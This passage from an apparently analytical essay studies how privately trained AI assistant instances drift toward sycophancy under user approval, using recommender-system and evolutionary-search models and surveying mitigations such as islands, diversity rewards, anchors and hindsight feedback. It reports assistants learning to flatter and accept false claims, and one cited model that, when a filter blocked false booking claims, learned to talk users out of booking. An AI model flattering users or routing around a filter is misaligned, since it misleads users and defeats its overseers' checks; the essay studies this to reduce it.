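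A small example shows how both can happen. Three customers each buy six things a month, each favoring a different category. A recommender then starts promoting vitamins to all of them. The table shows their monthly purchases before and after the change.

| | Batteries | Notebooks | Seeds | Vitamins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 5 → 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 → 3 |
| Accountant | 0 | 5 → 3 | 0 | 1 → 3 |
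| Gardener | 0 | 0 | 5 → 3 | 1 → 3 |
| All three | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 9 |

Each customer now divides their purchases evenly between two categories, so the individual Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0. But vitamins grow from a sixth of all purchases to half, which raises the collective coefficient from 0.08 to 0.25. The Jaccard index between any two customers stays at one third because it depends only on which categories they buy from, not on how much they buy.

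In the full simulation, the Jaccard index, which measures similarity between users, changed in a direction that depended on the recommender. It rose by up to 110% with LightGCN, which came to recommend only the 20 most popular categories. With NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study, it fell by up to 33%. Collective concentration under NeuMF was also about the same as it would have been without recommendations, at least when users followed every recommendation.

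This study measures "individual diversity" with a Gini coefficient that covers only the categories a customer has bought from, so a person who buys equally from two categories scores the same as one who buys equally from twenty.

### What carries over to assistants

An assistant that learns from approval also sees reactions only to the answers it has given. If the photographer's instance stops criticising photographs after one bad reaction, it can't find out whether the photographer would have welcomed criticism on another day. Instances that learn privately don't share ratings, but the first reactions they all get are to the release checkpoint's manner, much as the two film viewers both began with a drama.

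Krauth and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to reactions the system was unlikely to collect. In its simplest form, the weight is one divided by the probability of the recommendation. If an instance criticises one draft in 50 and praises the rest, a reaction to criticism would count 49 times as much as a reaction to praise. The simple form fails if the instance never criticises anything. It also corrects only the estimate of what the user approves of. If the photographer prefers flattery, a corrected instance would learn this more reliably.

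The biggest difference is that a recommender chooses among existing items, while an assistant writes its own answers. A film service can't make every film more flattering to the viewer, but an assistant can change its tone in every answer, whatever the subject. Counting shared items would miss this change, because two assistants that recommended entirely different films in the same gushing tone would have a Jaccard index of 0. An assistant can also use the same tone repeatedly, whereas Chaney's users could choose each item only once.

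### When tastes change too

In Chaney's simulation, users' tastes stayed fixed even as their choices changed. In other simulations, tastes change too. Winecoff and colleagues describe one by Ray Jiang and colleagues in which a user's liking for an item grows with every interaction.

The earlier drift model, in which each instance moves towards its user's preferred level of flattery, can include a similar effect. Suppose the preferred level depends on how much flattery the user already gets:

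$$\theta_i = c + u_i + g\,x_i.$$

As before, $c$ is the shared component, $u_i$ is the user-specific component and $x_i$ is the instance's current level of flattery. The new number $g$ measures how much the user's appetite grows with each unit received. The instance comes to rest when $x_i = \theta_i$, which gives

$$x_i^* = \frac{c + u_i}{1 - g} \qquad \text{for } g < 1.$$

Without random nudges, $c = 2$, a standard deviation of 0.5 in $u_i$ and fixed tastes ($g = 0$) give an average shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At $g = 0.5$, both figures double, so the instances end up further from the release checkpoint and from one another. At $g = 1$ or above, flattery that starts to rise never levels off. But people may tire of praise, and at $g = -0.5$ the average shift is only 1.33 and the standard deviation 0.33.

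The sign of $g$ determines whether users' reactions strengthen or weaken the shift, and it could differ from person to person. We can't learn the sign from simulations, because how users' tastes change is one of their built-in assumptions.

### Choosing between learners

A user who dislikes an assistant can also switch to another one. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study groups of users who divide their time among several learners. Each group moves towards the learner that serves it best, each learner adjusts to its current users, and neither plans ahead.

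Suppose one group of users wants brief answers, at 0 on a scale of detail, and an equally large group wants detailed answers, at 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer they want and the one they get. Two learners each serve half of each group and settle at 0.5, so everyone has a loss of 0.25. Then, by chance, the first learner gets 60% of the brief group and 40% of the detailed group, and the second gets the rest. Their best settings are now 0.4 and 0.6. The brief group has a loss of 0.16 with the first learner and 0.36 with the second, so more of its members switch to the first, which moves closer to 0. The detailed group moves to the second learner in the same way, until each learner serves one group with no loss.

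Dean and colleagues prove that stable outcomes are nearly always *segmented*, meaning that each group uses only one learner. A segmented outcome is stable if every group strictly prefers its own learner once the learners have adjusted as well as they can. A group can stay split between learners only if those learners serve it equally well and none could serve it better. Even then, a slight change in what the group wants can end the split.

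The proofs assume that losses are convex, as squared distances are, and that users and learners keep improving their position for as long as they can. Each move lowers the total loss or leaves it unchanged, which rules out endless cycles of improvement. In a simulation based on Californian census data, three learners predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and each group ended up with a single learner. In another simulation, with three equal groups and two learners, tiny initial differences determined which groups shared a learner.

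Now suppose every user also prefers a flattery level of 2. Both learners will move to 2, no matter how their users divide on detail. Since both then flatter equally, no user has a reason to switch over flattery. Dean and colleagues measure social welfare by users' losses, so they would count this outcome as an improvement.

Some users may want no flattery at all and still not get a learner that suits them. Let half of the users want detail at 0 and the other half at 2. In each half, 90% want flattery at 2 and 10% want it at 0. With two learners, at least two outcomes are stable:

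| How users divide | First learner | Second learner | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By detail | detail 0, flattery 1.8 | detail 2, flattery 1.8 | 0.36 |
| By flattery | detail 1, flattery 2 | detail 1, flattery 0 | 1.00 |

If users split by how much detail they want, the average loss is much lower, but the people who want candour still get nearly as much flattery as everyone else. They stay because the other learner is just as flattering and also gives them the wrong amount of detail. A third learner could give some of them a better choice. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, adding learners lowered the total loss, though some groups did worse.

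Habit can also keep users on a platform. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick their habitual platform with probability $\tau$ and the most accurate one otherwise. When $\tau$ is at least one half, a learner can settle into serving its loyal users and get no data from the others. It can then become arbitrarily bad for those others, even if a single model could serve the whole population well.

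Narang and colleagues found that an overspecialised learner could become less specialised by training partly on other models' predictions, which is a form of pooling. In a test on census data, this raised one learner's accuracy across the whole population from about 60% to 78%.

Stored memories probably strengthen users' habit of staying with one assistant, because a user who switches has to move the memories or start again. The extreme case is an instance that only ever serves one person. It learns nothing about other people, which does no harm until somebody copies it for another user.

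### When rivals specialise and when they imitate

Competition can create differences even between learners that start out identical. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), eight learners forecast things such as the weather, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions kept switching, for example between clear, cloudy and rainy weather, and the learners could choose among five forecasting methods. All eight competed in each round, but only the winner updated what it had learned. A learner that won in rainy weather therefore became better at forecasting rain and more likely to win again in those conditions.

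Li scored each learner from 0 (equally attached to all regimes) to 1 (attached to just one). Competing learners averaged 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. Li's main figure of 0.75 depends on adding a bonus for learners competing in their favourite regime. The score is calculated separately for each learner, so eight learners that all specialised in rain would each score 1 without differing from one another.

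According to Li, specialisation needs several regimes, methods that suit some regimes better than others, and rewards that only a few learners can win. If the weather never changed, the learners would have no separate niches.

Producers of films or songs face a related choice between finding a niche and making what everyone else makes. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each item as a list of numbers $p$ measuring attributes such as drama and comedy, and each user as a list of how much they value each attribute. The recommender shows each user the item they value most. A producer gains 1 for each user reached and pays $\|p\|^\beta$ to make the item, where $\|p\|$ is the item's overall quality and $\beta$ sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

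Suppose one viewer cares only about drama and another only about comedy. A film worth 1 to one viewer and nothing to the other costs 1 to make, so two such films, one for each viewer, cost 2. Under the ordinary (Euclidean) measure of length, a single film worth 1 to both has quality $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $(\sqrt{2})^\beta$, which is 1.41 at $\beta = 1$, exactly 2 at $\beta = 2$ and 2.83 at $\beta = 3$. The mixed film is cheaper than the two films only when $\beta$ is below 2.

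The same threshold appears in the full model, where producers compete. For two equally large groups whose tastes lie at an angle $\theta$ to each other, all producers can settle on one genre if and only if

$$\beta \le \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}.$$

The limit is 2 for the drama and comedy viewers, whose tastes are at right angles, and 4 for tastes 60 degrees apart. The limit grows without bound as the tastes become identical. Producers therefore imitate one another when users want similar things or when it is easy to please everybody at once, and specialise otherwise. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya and Vangala, 2024) also finds that producers specialise when they compete for engagement, with each concentrating on a single feature.

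In Jagadeesan's model, a producer who adds drama at the expense of comedy may win one viewer and lose the other, but higher quality improves the producer's chances with both. A trait that nearly all users reward works like quality in this respect, even if it does them no good. Flattery also takes an assistant almost no effort to produce. Even if one company's assistant specialised in photography and another's in accounting, competition would still push both to flatter. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* competed for a single audience, so they had even less incentive to specialise.

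### No rivals for one user's approval

Li's learners compete for the same wins, and Jagadeesan's producers compete for the same viewers, so they do worse when others do the same thing. This pressure creates specialists in both models, but private instances don't face it. The photographer's approval of their own instance doesn't depend on what the accountant's instance does. Instances can still differ by chance or because their users differ, but they aren't rewarded for being different.

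Products still compete, and people can divide their work among them as well as switch completely. Dean and colleagues note that the groups in their model can also represent tasks. The photographer might use one assistant for encouragement and another to find faults in a contract, and each assistant would then learn from approval for a different job. This could keep a candid assistant in use, as long as people know when they need one.

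When users leave, the approval signal in favour of flattery can also grow stronger, even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose 1,000 people use one pooled model. Flattery raises approval by 2 points among 700 of them and lowers it by 2 points among the other 300, so the average gain is 0.8. The model learns to flatter, and half of the 300 leave. Among the 850 who remain, the average gain is 1.29, so the next round of training pushes the model harder towards flattery. If the other 150 also leave, the average gain reaches 2. The company's satisfaction ratings would rise too, which would make the loss of users easy to overlook. Private instances might keep more of these users, because each instance could learn to stop flattering a person who dislikes it.

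## Methods that keep instances different

Developers who want to keep private instances different can borrow methods from evolutionary computing, where programmers have long tried to stop populations of solutions from becoming too alike. Developers need to know whether each method preserves the spread between instances and whether it reduces their parallel shift towards sycophancy.

### Isolation and islands

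The simplest method is to give every user separate weights or a separate memory store and never combine them. The instances then exchange nothing that could reduce their spread. But isolation doesn't reduce the shift, as the drift model showed.

Full isolation also stops useful lessons from spreading. An *island model* is a compromise that divides a population into groups, called islands, whose members mostly copy one another. Occasionally, copies from one island replace members of another. The *migration rate* is the share of an island's members replaced this way each round. *TIDE* (2026) explains that closer connections between islands spread good traits faster but preserve less local variety.

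A small extension of the drift model shows how rare migration has to be. In each round, the instances on an island close a fraction $\eta$ of the gap to their users' average taste. Copies of instances picked at random from the whole population then replace a fraction $m$ of every island. If the average tastes on two islands differ by $\Delta$, the average instances on those islands end up differing by

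$$D = \frac{\eta(1-m)}{\eta + m - \eta m}\,\Delta.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, this gives:

| Migration rate per round | Share of the difference in taste that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% |

Migration therefore has to be rare compared with the speed of learning. Average flattery is the same in every row because random copying doesn't favour flattering instances. But real systems usually copy the best performers. *MiGrATe* (2025) sends a percentage of each island's top solutions to its neighbours in a ring, and *CUCo* (2026) sends them to randomly chosen islands. If user approval were the score, each migration would spread flattery, and average flattery would shift more than under full isolation.

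Recent systems use islands to help language models search for better programs, formulas or materials. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), merging all the islands into one pool hurt results more than any other change tested, because the search collapsed towards a few dominant patterns. Migration worked best when it began only after an island had stopped improving. In *LLEMA* (2025), islands with separate memories of successes and failures diverged early, and about five islands gave the best results on a fixed budget.

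More isolation between islands (separately evolving populations) doesn't always improve results. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), results improved steadily as the chance of combining programs from different islands rose from 0 to 0.5, the highest value tested. These experiments mostly measure the quality of the best solution, so they are only indirect evidence about how different the solutions are.

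*DEI* (2026) measures variety more directly, by counting how many cells of a grid of behaviours a search fills. When four search processes exchanged solutions and all ran the same language model, they filled no more cells than a single process with the same total budget. When they ran different models, they filled 28% more. Instances of one release all start from the same model, so dividing them into islands may add few differences of its own, though it can protect those that their users create.

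### Slower and weaker selection

To limit the loss of variety and the bias towards quick gains in ordinary population-based training (PBT), Doulazmi and colleagues designed *multiple-frequencies population-based training* (MF-PBT). It divides 32 simulated robot controllers into four groups of eight, which go through selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps. At each selection, a group ranks its members and treats each quarter differently:

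1. The top quarter continues training and supplies copies.
2. The next quarter continues unchanged.
3. Better controllers from other groups can replace members of the third quarter.
4. Altered copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter.

A controller that migrates to a faster group keeps both its weights and its hyperparameters. One that migrates to a slower group keeps only its weights and takes its hyperparameters from the best member of that group. This protects slower groups from hyperparameters that give quick gains but limit later learning.

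The table shows the typical score of the best controller after a billion steps, over seven runs.

| Task | Random search, no copying | Ordinary PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

MF-PBT beat random search by 6% to 36%. It also had the highest score on every task after 50 million steps, so the slow groups didn't hold back its early progress. The best selection interval differed by task, with 50 million steps working best on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Removing migration or making its rules symmetric gave worse results. Doulazmi and colleagues did not measure variety directly, but MF-PBT also improved scores when all controllers had the same fixed hyperparameters, which suggests that it preserved useful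 differences in their weights.

A developer could compare the approval ratings of some instances weekly and others yearly. If candour earns more approval over a year, candid instances could survive in the yearly group and later replace flattering ones in the weekly group. But if flattery earns more approval even over a year, selection will favour it in both groups.

Weaker selection has a similar limit, because it slows the population's shift toward flattery but doesn't stop it. It does leave more variety at any given level of flattery. In the earlier bell-curve example, two rounds of replacement at a correlation of 0.5 between flattery and ratings would shift the population almost as far as one round at a correlation of 1, but would remove only about 20% of the variance instead of 40%.

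### Rewards for being different

Another approach is to reward instances for being unlike the rest. Doulazmi and colleagues mention *niching*, a family of techniques that penalise a loss of diversity, as the usual remedy in evolutionary algorithms. One of the oldest, *fitness sharing*, divides each instance's score by the number of others like it:

$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - d/\sigma & \text{if } d < \sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

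Here $f_i$ is the original score, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the behaviour of instances $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the distance at which two instances no longer count as similar. The sum includes instance $i$ itself, so an instance that isn't similar to any other keeps its full score.

Suppose flattering instances get a rating of 9 and candid ones get 5. With ordinary copying, the candid instances eventually disappear. Fitness sharing divides each instance's rating by the number of instances like it, so a population of 14 is in balance with 9 flattering instances and 5 candid ones, each with a shared score of 1. This works only if the distance used to compare instances measures candour. If it measures only topic, the ratings of flattering and candid instances on the same topic are divided by the same number, and the candid ones still disappear.

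*Novelty search* gives a bonus for an instance's distance from the others. Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training*, add up these distances to get a novelty score:

$$S_i = \sum_j d(b_i, b_j),$$

where $b_i$ describes the behaviour of model $i$. They first pick a set of models that perform well and then keep the most novel of those, because novelty alone is a poor guide to quality. If every instance gave the right tax deadline, a pure novelty bonus would reward a wrong one. Liang and colleagues also switch novelty selection on and off, so that periods of exploration alternate with periods of improvement.

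Another drawback of adding up distances is that two groups of identical instances can score higher than instances that all differ, as Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if two instances are at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 and two are at 10, the average distance between pairs is 6.7. If the four are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, the average is only 5.6.

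Parker-Holder and colleagues instead use the determinant of a table of similarities:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_i - \phi_j\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\phi_i$ lists what instance $i$ does in a set of test situations, and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two instances with similarity $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$. For a population of any size, the determinant is 0 whenever two instances are identical, so the two tight clusters score 0 and the evenly spaced instances score above 0.

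In one test, a simulated agent had to move away from its goal at first to get round a wall. Populations of five trained with the determinant succeeded in all ten runs, while ordinary evolution and novelty search got stuck. Novelty search also failed on four tasks that had essentially one good solution, because it abandoned successful behaviour for new behaviour. The determinant method lost little performance on those tasks, partly because it adjusted the weight on diversity during training.

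The sharing penalty, the novelty score and the determinant depend only on differences between instances, so none of them changes if every instance accepts 30 more false claims. They also don't distinguish between an instance that stands out by becoming more candid than the rest and one that stands out by becoming more flattering.

### A grid full of sycophants

MAP-Elites is the best-known method for collecting solutions that are both good and varied. Its user chooses some traits and divides their possible values into a grid. The steps, as *DéjàQ* (2026) applies them to training questions for a language model, are as follows:

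1. Put each starting item in the cell that matches its traits.
2. Pick an item from the grid and alter it.
3. Work out which cell the altered item belongs in and score it.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the item already there.

An item competes only within its own cell, so a mediocre item with rare traits can outlast a much better item elsewhere. But this protects variety only along the chosen traits. Suppose a developer collects assistants by tone and topic and uses user approval as the score. In every cell, an assistant that accepts about 40 false claims out of 100 gets a slightly higher rating than one that accepts 10. The final grid might look like this, with each entry showing the number of false claims accepted:

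| | Photography | Tax | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 38 | 41 | 36 |
| Warm | 44 | 40 | 45 |
| Playful | 42 | 39 | 43 |

All nine cells are full, so the usual measure of coverage is 100%. The assistants differ in tone and topic, but all are sycophantic. If the developer replaces tone with candour as an axis, the grid will keep a candid assistant for each topic even if the flattering one has better ratings, though the candid assistants will help only the people who use them. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024) does something similar, using scores on different tasks as the axes of its grid. A sycophancy test could be another axis.

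### Recent uses in language models

Most of the recent work on language models is about keeping one model's answers varied during training, rather than keeping separate instances different. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) applies the determinant to groups of answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a classifier to judge whether answers differ in meaning, and rewards answers that are both good and different. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) adds a bonus based on the model's internal activity. With this bonus, training no longer reduced the share of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

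*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) used MAP-Elites to train a small model to write database queries. Before training, the original model searched for different ways to answer each of 1,000 questions, and the MAP-Elites grid kept the shortest correct query for each approach. Training then rewarded correct answers as usual and gave a 5% weight to reproducing the stored queries.

On two sets of questions, the trained model retained 62% and 60% of the original model's correct strategies, while four other training methods retained 30% to 39%. On the first set, it found 9.1 different correct strategies per question in 128 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the best alternative, although both solved about the same share of questions. The method still lost some variety on questions with two valid readings, where 128 attempts covered both readings 27% of the time, compared with 37% for the original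 model and 14% for the best alternative.

This success also depended on being able to run each query and check the result. If answers had been stored based on user approval instead, the collection could have kept many different answers that all agreed with a false claim.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolved populations of language models in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. They merged the weights of existing models, added random changes and kept models that solved different tasks from better-performing models. On average across four model families, eight evolved models together solved 10.2% more benchmark questions than a single much larger model, counting a question as solved if any of the eight got it right. But the gain over eight attempts by one ordinary small model was only 2.0%, so most of the advantage came from having eight tries.

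Picking the right answer is also harder than having it somewhere in the population. With one model family, the eight models' answers included the right one 8.8% more often than the large model's did, but the eight did 2.2% worse when the system had to choose a single answer. A user with access to many different assistants would also struggle to tell which one was right.

### Varied judges

Developers can also collect approval from different groups of people. This widens the range of behaviour if each group trains separate instances, or if one model can learn which answers suit which group. Averaging the ratings across groups can undo this effect.

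Suppose flattery raises approval by 2 points in one group and lowers it by 1 point in another group of the same size. If the instances are trained separately, half learn to flatter and half learn not to. If their rewards are pooled, flattery raises the average by 0.5 points, so everyone gets a flattering model. If flattery instead lowered approval by 3 points in the second group, the average would fall by 0.5 points and no one would get a flattering model. Averaging always removes the differences between instances, but it can reduce the overall shift toward flattery if enough judges strongly dislike it.

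Varied judges also need varied answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that standard ways of collecting preferences failed to teach models the range of human values because the candidate answers were too alike. Deliberately making the candidates differ helped models learn more of that range.

Judges can also value different things and still all encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 20 models with AI judges that each emphasised a different value. All except the one whose judge emphasised mentorship agreed inappropriately more often than a model trained with a neutral judge. The team didn't pick these values at random, so the result doesn't describe judges in general. But if these 20 judges formed a panel, nearly all of them would encourage inappropriate agreement despite their differently named values.

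Letting people veto answers can work better than averaging their ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models to consider other people affected by a user's personal conflict. A fixed copy of the model names three such people, then simulates whether they and the user would each accept or veto ten candidate answers. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes. If the user gives a flattering answer 3 points and two other people give it −1 each, its average is positive, but a single veto is enough to reject it.

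The method cut the model's endorsement of users' stated plans to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. In conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the poster, the model cleared 34.1% of posters, down from 75.0%. When the two sides of a conflict told their stories separately, the model cleared both 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%. But it also criticised blameless posters more often in the ordinary Reddit test. The simulated people all came from the same model, and each trained model treated everyone the same way, so these results are evidence that the method makes instances shift less, not that it makes them differ more from one another.

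Changing the judges may also come too late to prevent sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that much of it was already present before training on preferences began. All instances of one release would start with this sycophancy, so it wouldn't count as a parallel shift.

### Do different instances catch each other's mistakes?

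Someone might object that diversity is a safeguard even if it doesn't make the average instance less sycophantic. The accountant's instance might catch what the photographer's instance misses, because different instances fail in different ways.

How well this works depends on how often both instances make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

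$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The table shows this for two copies of the release checkpoint, which each accept 10% of false claims, and for the two instances from the drift model that had come to accept 32% and 59%.

| | Both accept if $\rho = 0$ | Both accept if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 1% | 4% |
| After learning from approval | 19% | 26% |

The two instances have become very different, but even with completely independent errors, the second now misses 19 times as many shared mistakes as before. A shared approval signal therefore weakens the safeguard by making every instance wrong more often. It can also make their errors more correlated if users reward agreement on the same kinds of question.

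Measured error correlations between models are far from zero. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in the models' individual error rates mattered more than their families.

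Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. People themselves disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.

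Questions with clearer answers give a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

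These studies compare different models. Instances of one release also share their original training, so their errors are probably more correlated, at least until separate learning changes them greatly. No one seems to have measured this correlation for instances trained on different users' approval.

How a user asks for a second opinion also matters. If the photographer tells the accountant's instance what they believe, it may agree for the same reason the photographer's own instance did. Describing the question without revealing their view gives a sycophantic instance no stance to agree with.

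Even without cross-checking, diversity limits how many users an accidental fault affects. A fault that arises by chance in one isolated instance affects one user, while the same fault in shared weights affects everyone. Diversity offers much less protection against a habit that nearly all users reward.

### The methods compared

| Method | Preserves spread? | Reduces the shift towards sycophancy? | Evidence |
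|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights or memories | Yes | No | Moderate: mathematical models and bacteria, but no long test with real users |
| Islands with rare migration | Yes, mainly between islands | No, and copying popular instances can increase it | Moderate for better search, weak for assistants |
| Slower or weaker selection | Partly, by delaying losses | Only if candour wins more approval in the long run | Good for simulated robots, weak for assistants |
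| Fitness sharing, novelty search and determinants | Yes, on the traits they measure | Not by themselves; sharing can protect candid instances if it measures candour | Good in simulations, early for language models |
| MAP-Elites | Yes, along the chosen traits | Only if candour is one of them and people use the candid instances | Good for database queries, untested with user approval |
| Varied judges with separate instances | Yes, if their tastes differ | Only where judges dislike flattery | Weak: mostly inferred from preference data |
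| Varied judges averaged together | No | Only if dislike of flattery outweighs liking for it | Moderate for the loss of variety, weak for the shift |
| Vetoes by other affected people | No | Yes, with some excess criticism | Moderate: four model families, but simulated people |

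## Methods that change what all instances are pushed towards

Rewards for diversity don't limit flattery that rises in every instance at once. To limit it, a developer has to change what all instances are pushed towards or keep undoing the effects of that push. Either approach can also remove things that users wanted their instances to learn.

### Anchoring instances to the release checkpoint

An *anchor* penalises an instance for moving away from the release checkpoint. In the drift model the checkpoint is at 0, so an anchor of strength $\lambda$ adds a pull back towards 0 at every step:

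$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \eta\big(\theta_i - x_i(t)\big) - \lambda x_i(t) + \varepsilon_i(t).$$

Apart from the random nudges, the instance comes to rest where the two pulls balance:

$$x_i^* = \frac{\eta\,\theta_i}{\eta+\lambda}.$$

With $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, every instance stops halfway to its user's target. Average flattery falls from 2 to 1, and the standard deviation due to users' tastes falls from 0.5 to 0.25. On the earlier scale, a typical instance accepts about 23 false claims out of 100 instead of 45. But if the anchor acts on every trait, it also halves the changes that users wanted, such as the shift towards short answers for the accountant.

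An anchor that pulls equally hard in every period also restrains light users' instances more than heavy users'. Suppose a heavy user and a light user both have a target of 2, but the heavy user's instance learns at $\eta = 0.1$ and the light user's at $\eta = 0.02$. Without an anchor, both instances eventually reach 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the heavy user's instance stops at 1.00 and the light user's at 0.33, so the gap between them becomes permanent.

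Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effects of a uniform anchor. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on subtly harmful answers about coding, law, medicine and security. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their anchor penalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original ones. The penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 90% to 92%.

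The team then tried the anchor on harmless tasks. In one, the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 1% or less to between 30% and 38%, but with the anchor the model learned nothing. In another, the model had to answer questions in Faroese, which it couldn't do at all before training. It reached 45% with the anchor and 42% without. The anchor kept the model from learning something that contradicted its habits, but not from adding to its knowledge. An anchored instance might therefore also fail to learn a user's unusual meaning for a familiar term. Most of these scores come from single runs, and none of them measures sycophancy.

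### Anchoring only the sycophancy

Pulling on flattery alone would avoid most of this downside. Suppose users also have targets for the amount of detail, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table leaves out random nudges.

| Anchor | Average flattery | Standard deviation of flattery | Standard deviation of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ on both traits | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
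| $\lambda = 0.9$ on both traits | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| $\lambda = 0.9$ on flattery only | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes that the developer can measure flattery exactly. If half of the flattery is open agreement and half is omitted criticism, and the detector recognises only open agreement, average flattery ends at 1.1 instead of 0.2. Training may also push the model towards whatever the detector misses. When a filter stopped Williams and colleagues' model from claiming false bookings, the model learned to talk users out of booking. If the detector misclassifies warmth as flattery, the anchor removes warmth too.

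For training with a reward model, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement with false claims from rising. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim in prompt $x$:

$$k(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_{\text{agree}}(x)}{M_{\text{correct}}(x)}\right\}.$$

Here $M_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its correcting answers. If every agreeing answer earns $\delta$ more reward, the penalty is $\delta$. In the earlier example, where raters chose the agreeing answer 59% of the time, a penalty of 0.36 would keep the model at 10 false claims out of 100, however strongly it is optimised. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is 0 and training can still make the model more truthful.

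Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction produces the model closest to what uncorrected training would have produced, among all models meeting this condition. They have not tested the correction. They expect the detector to be the main difficulty, because users often only imply what they believe and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. The method also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

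A detector that treats every change of mind as sycophancy will also flag justified ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if it also stops the model from updating when it should. The accountant's assistant might then give fewer compliments but also ignore a justified correction, such as "you used last year's tax rate". *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that sycophancy and self-correction are hard to separate when a model must reply briefly. When the model has room to reason, they are easier to distinguish, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Tests of an anchor should therefore let models answer in full, and count how often users talk them out of wrong answers as well as right ones.

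### Feedback after the consequences

A developer can also change what earns reward. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models in *RLHS* as shopping assistants for simulated customers. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but had to ask the assistant which products met it. In ordinary training, the customer rated the assistant at the end of the conversation, while in *hindsight* training the customer learned whether the chosen product met the requirement before giving a rating.

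A larger language model simulated both the customers and the outcomes. Even a simulated outcome can help, because the assistant's claims don't affect it. For example, an assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution can raise the customer's expectations without changing the product's actual resolution.

The team then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

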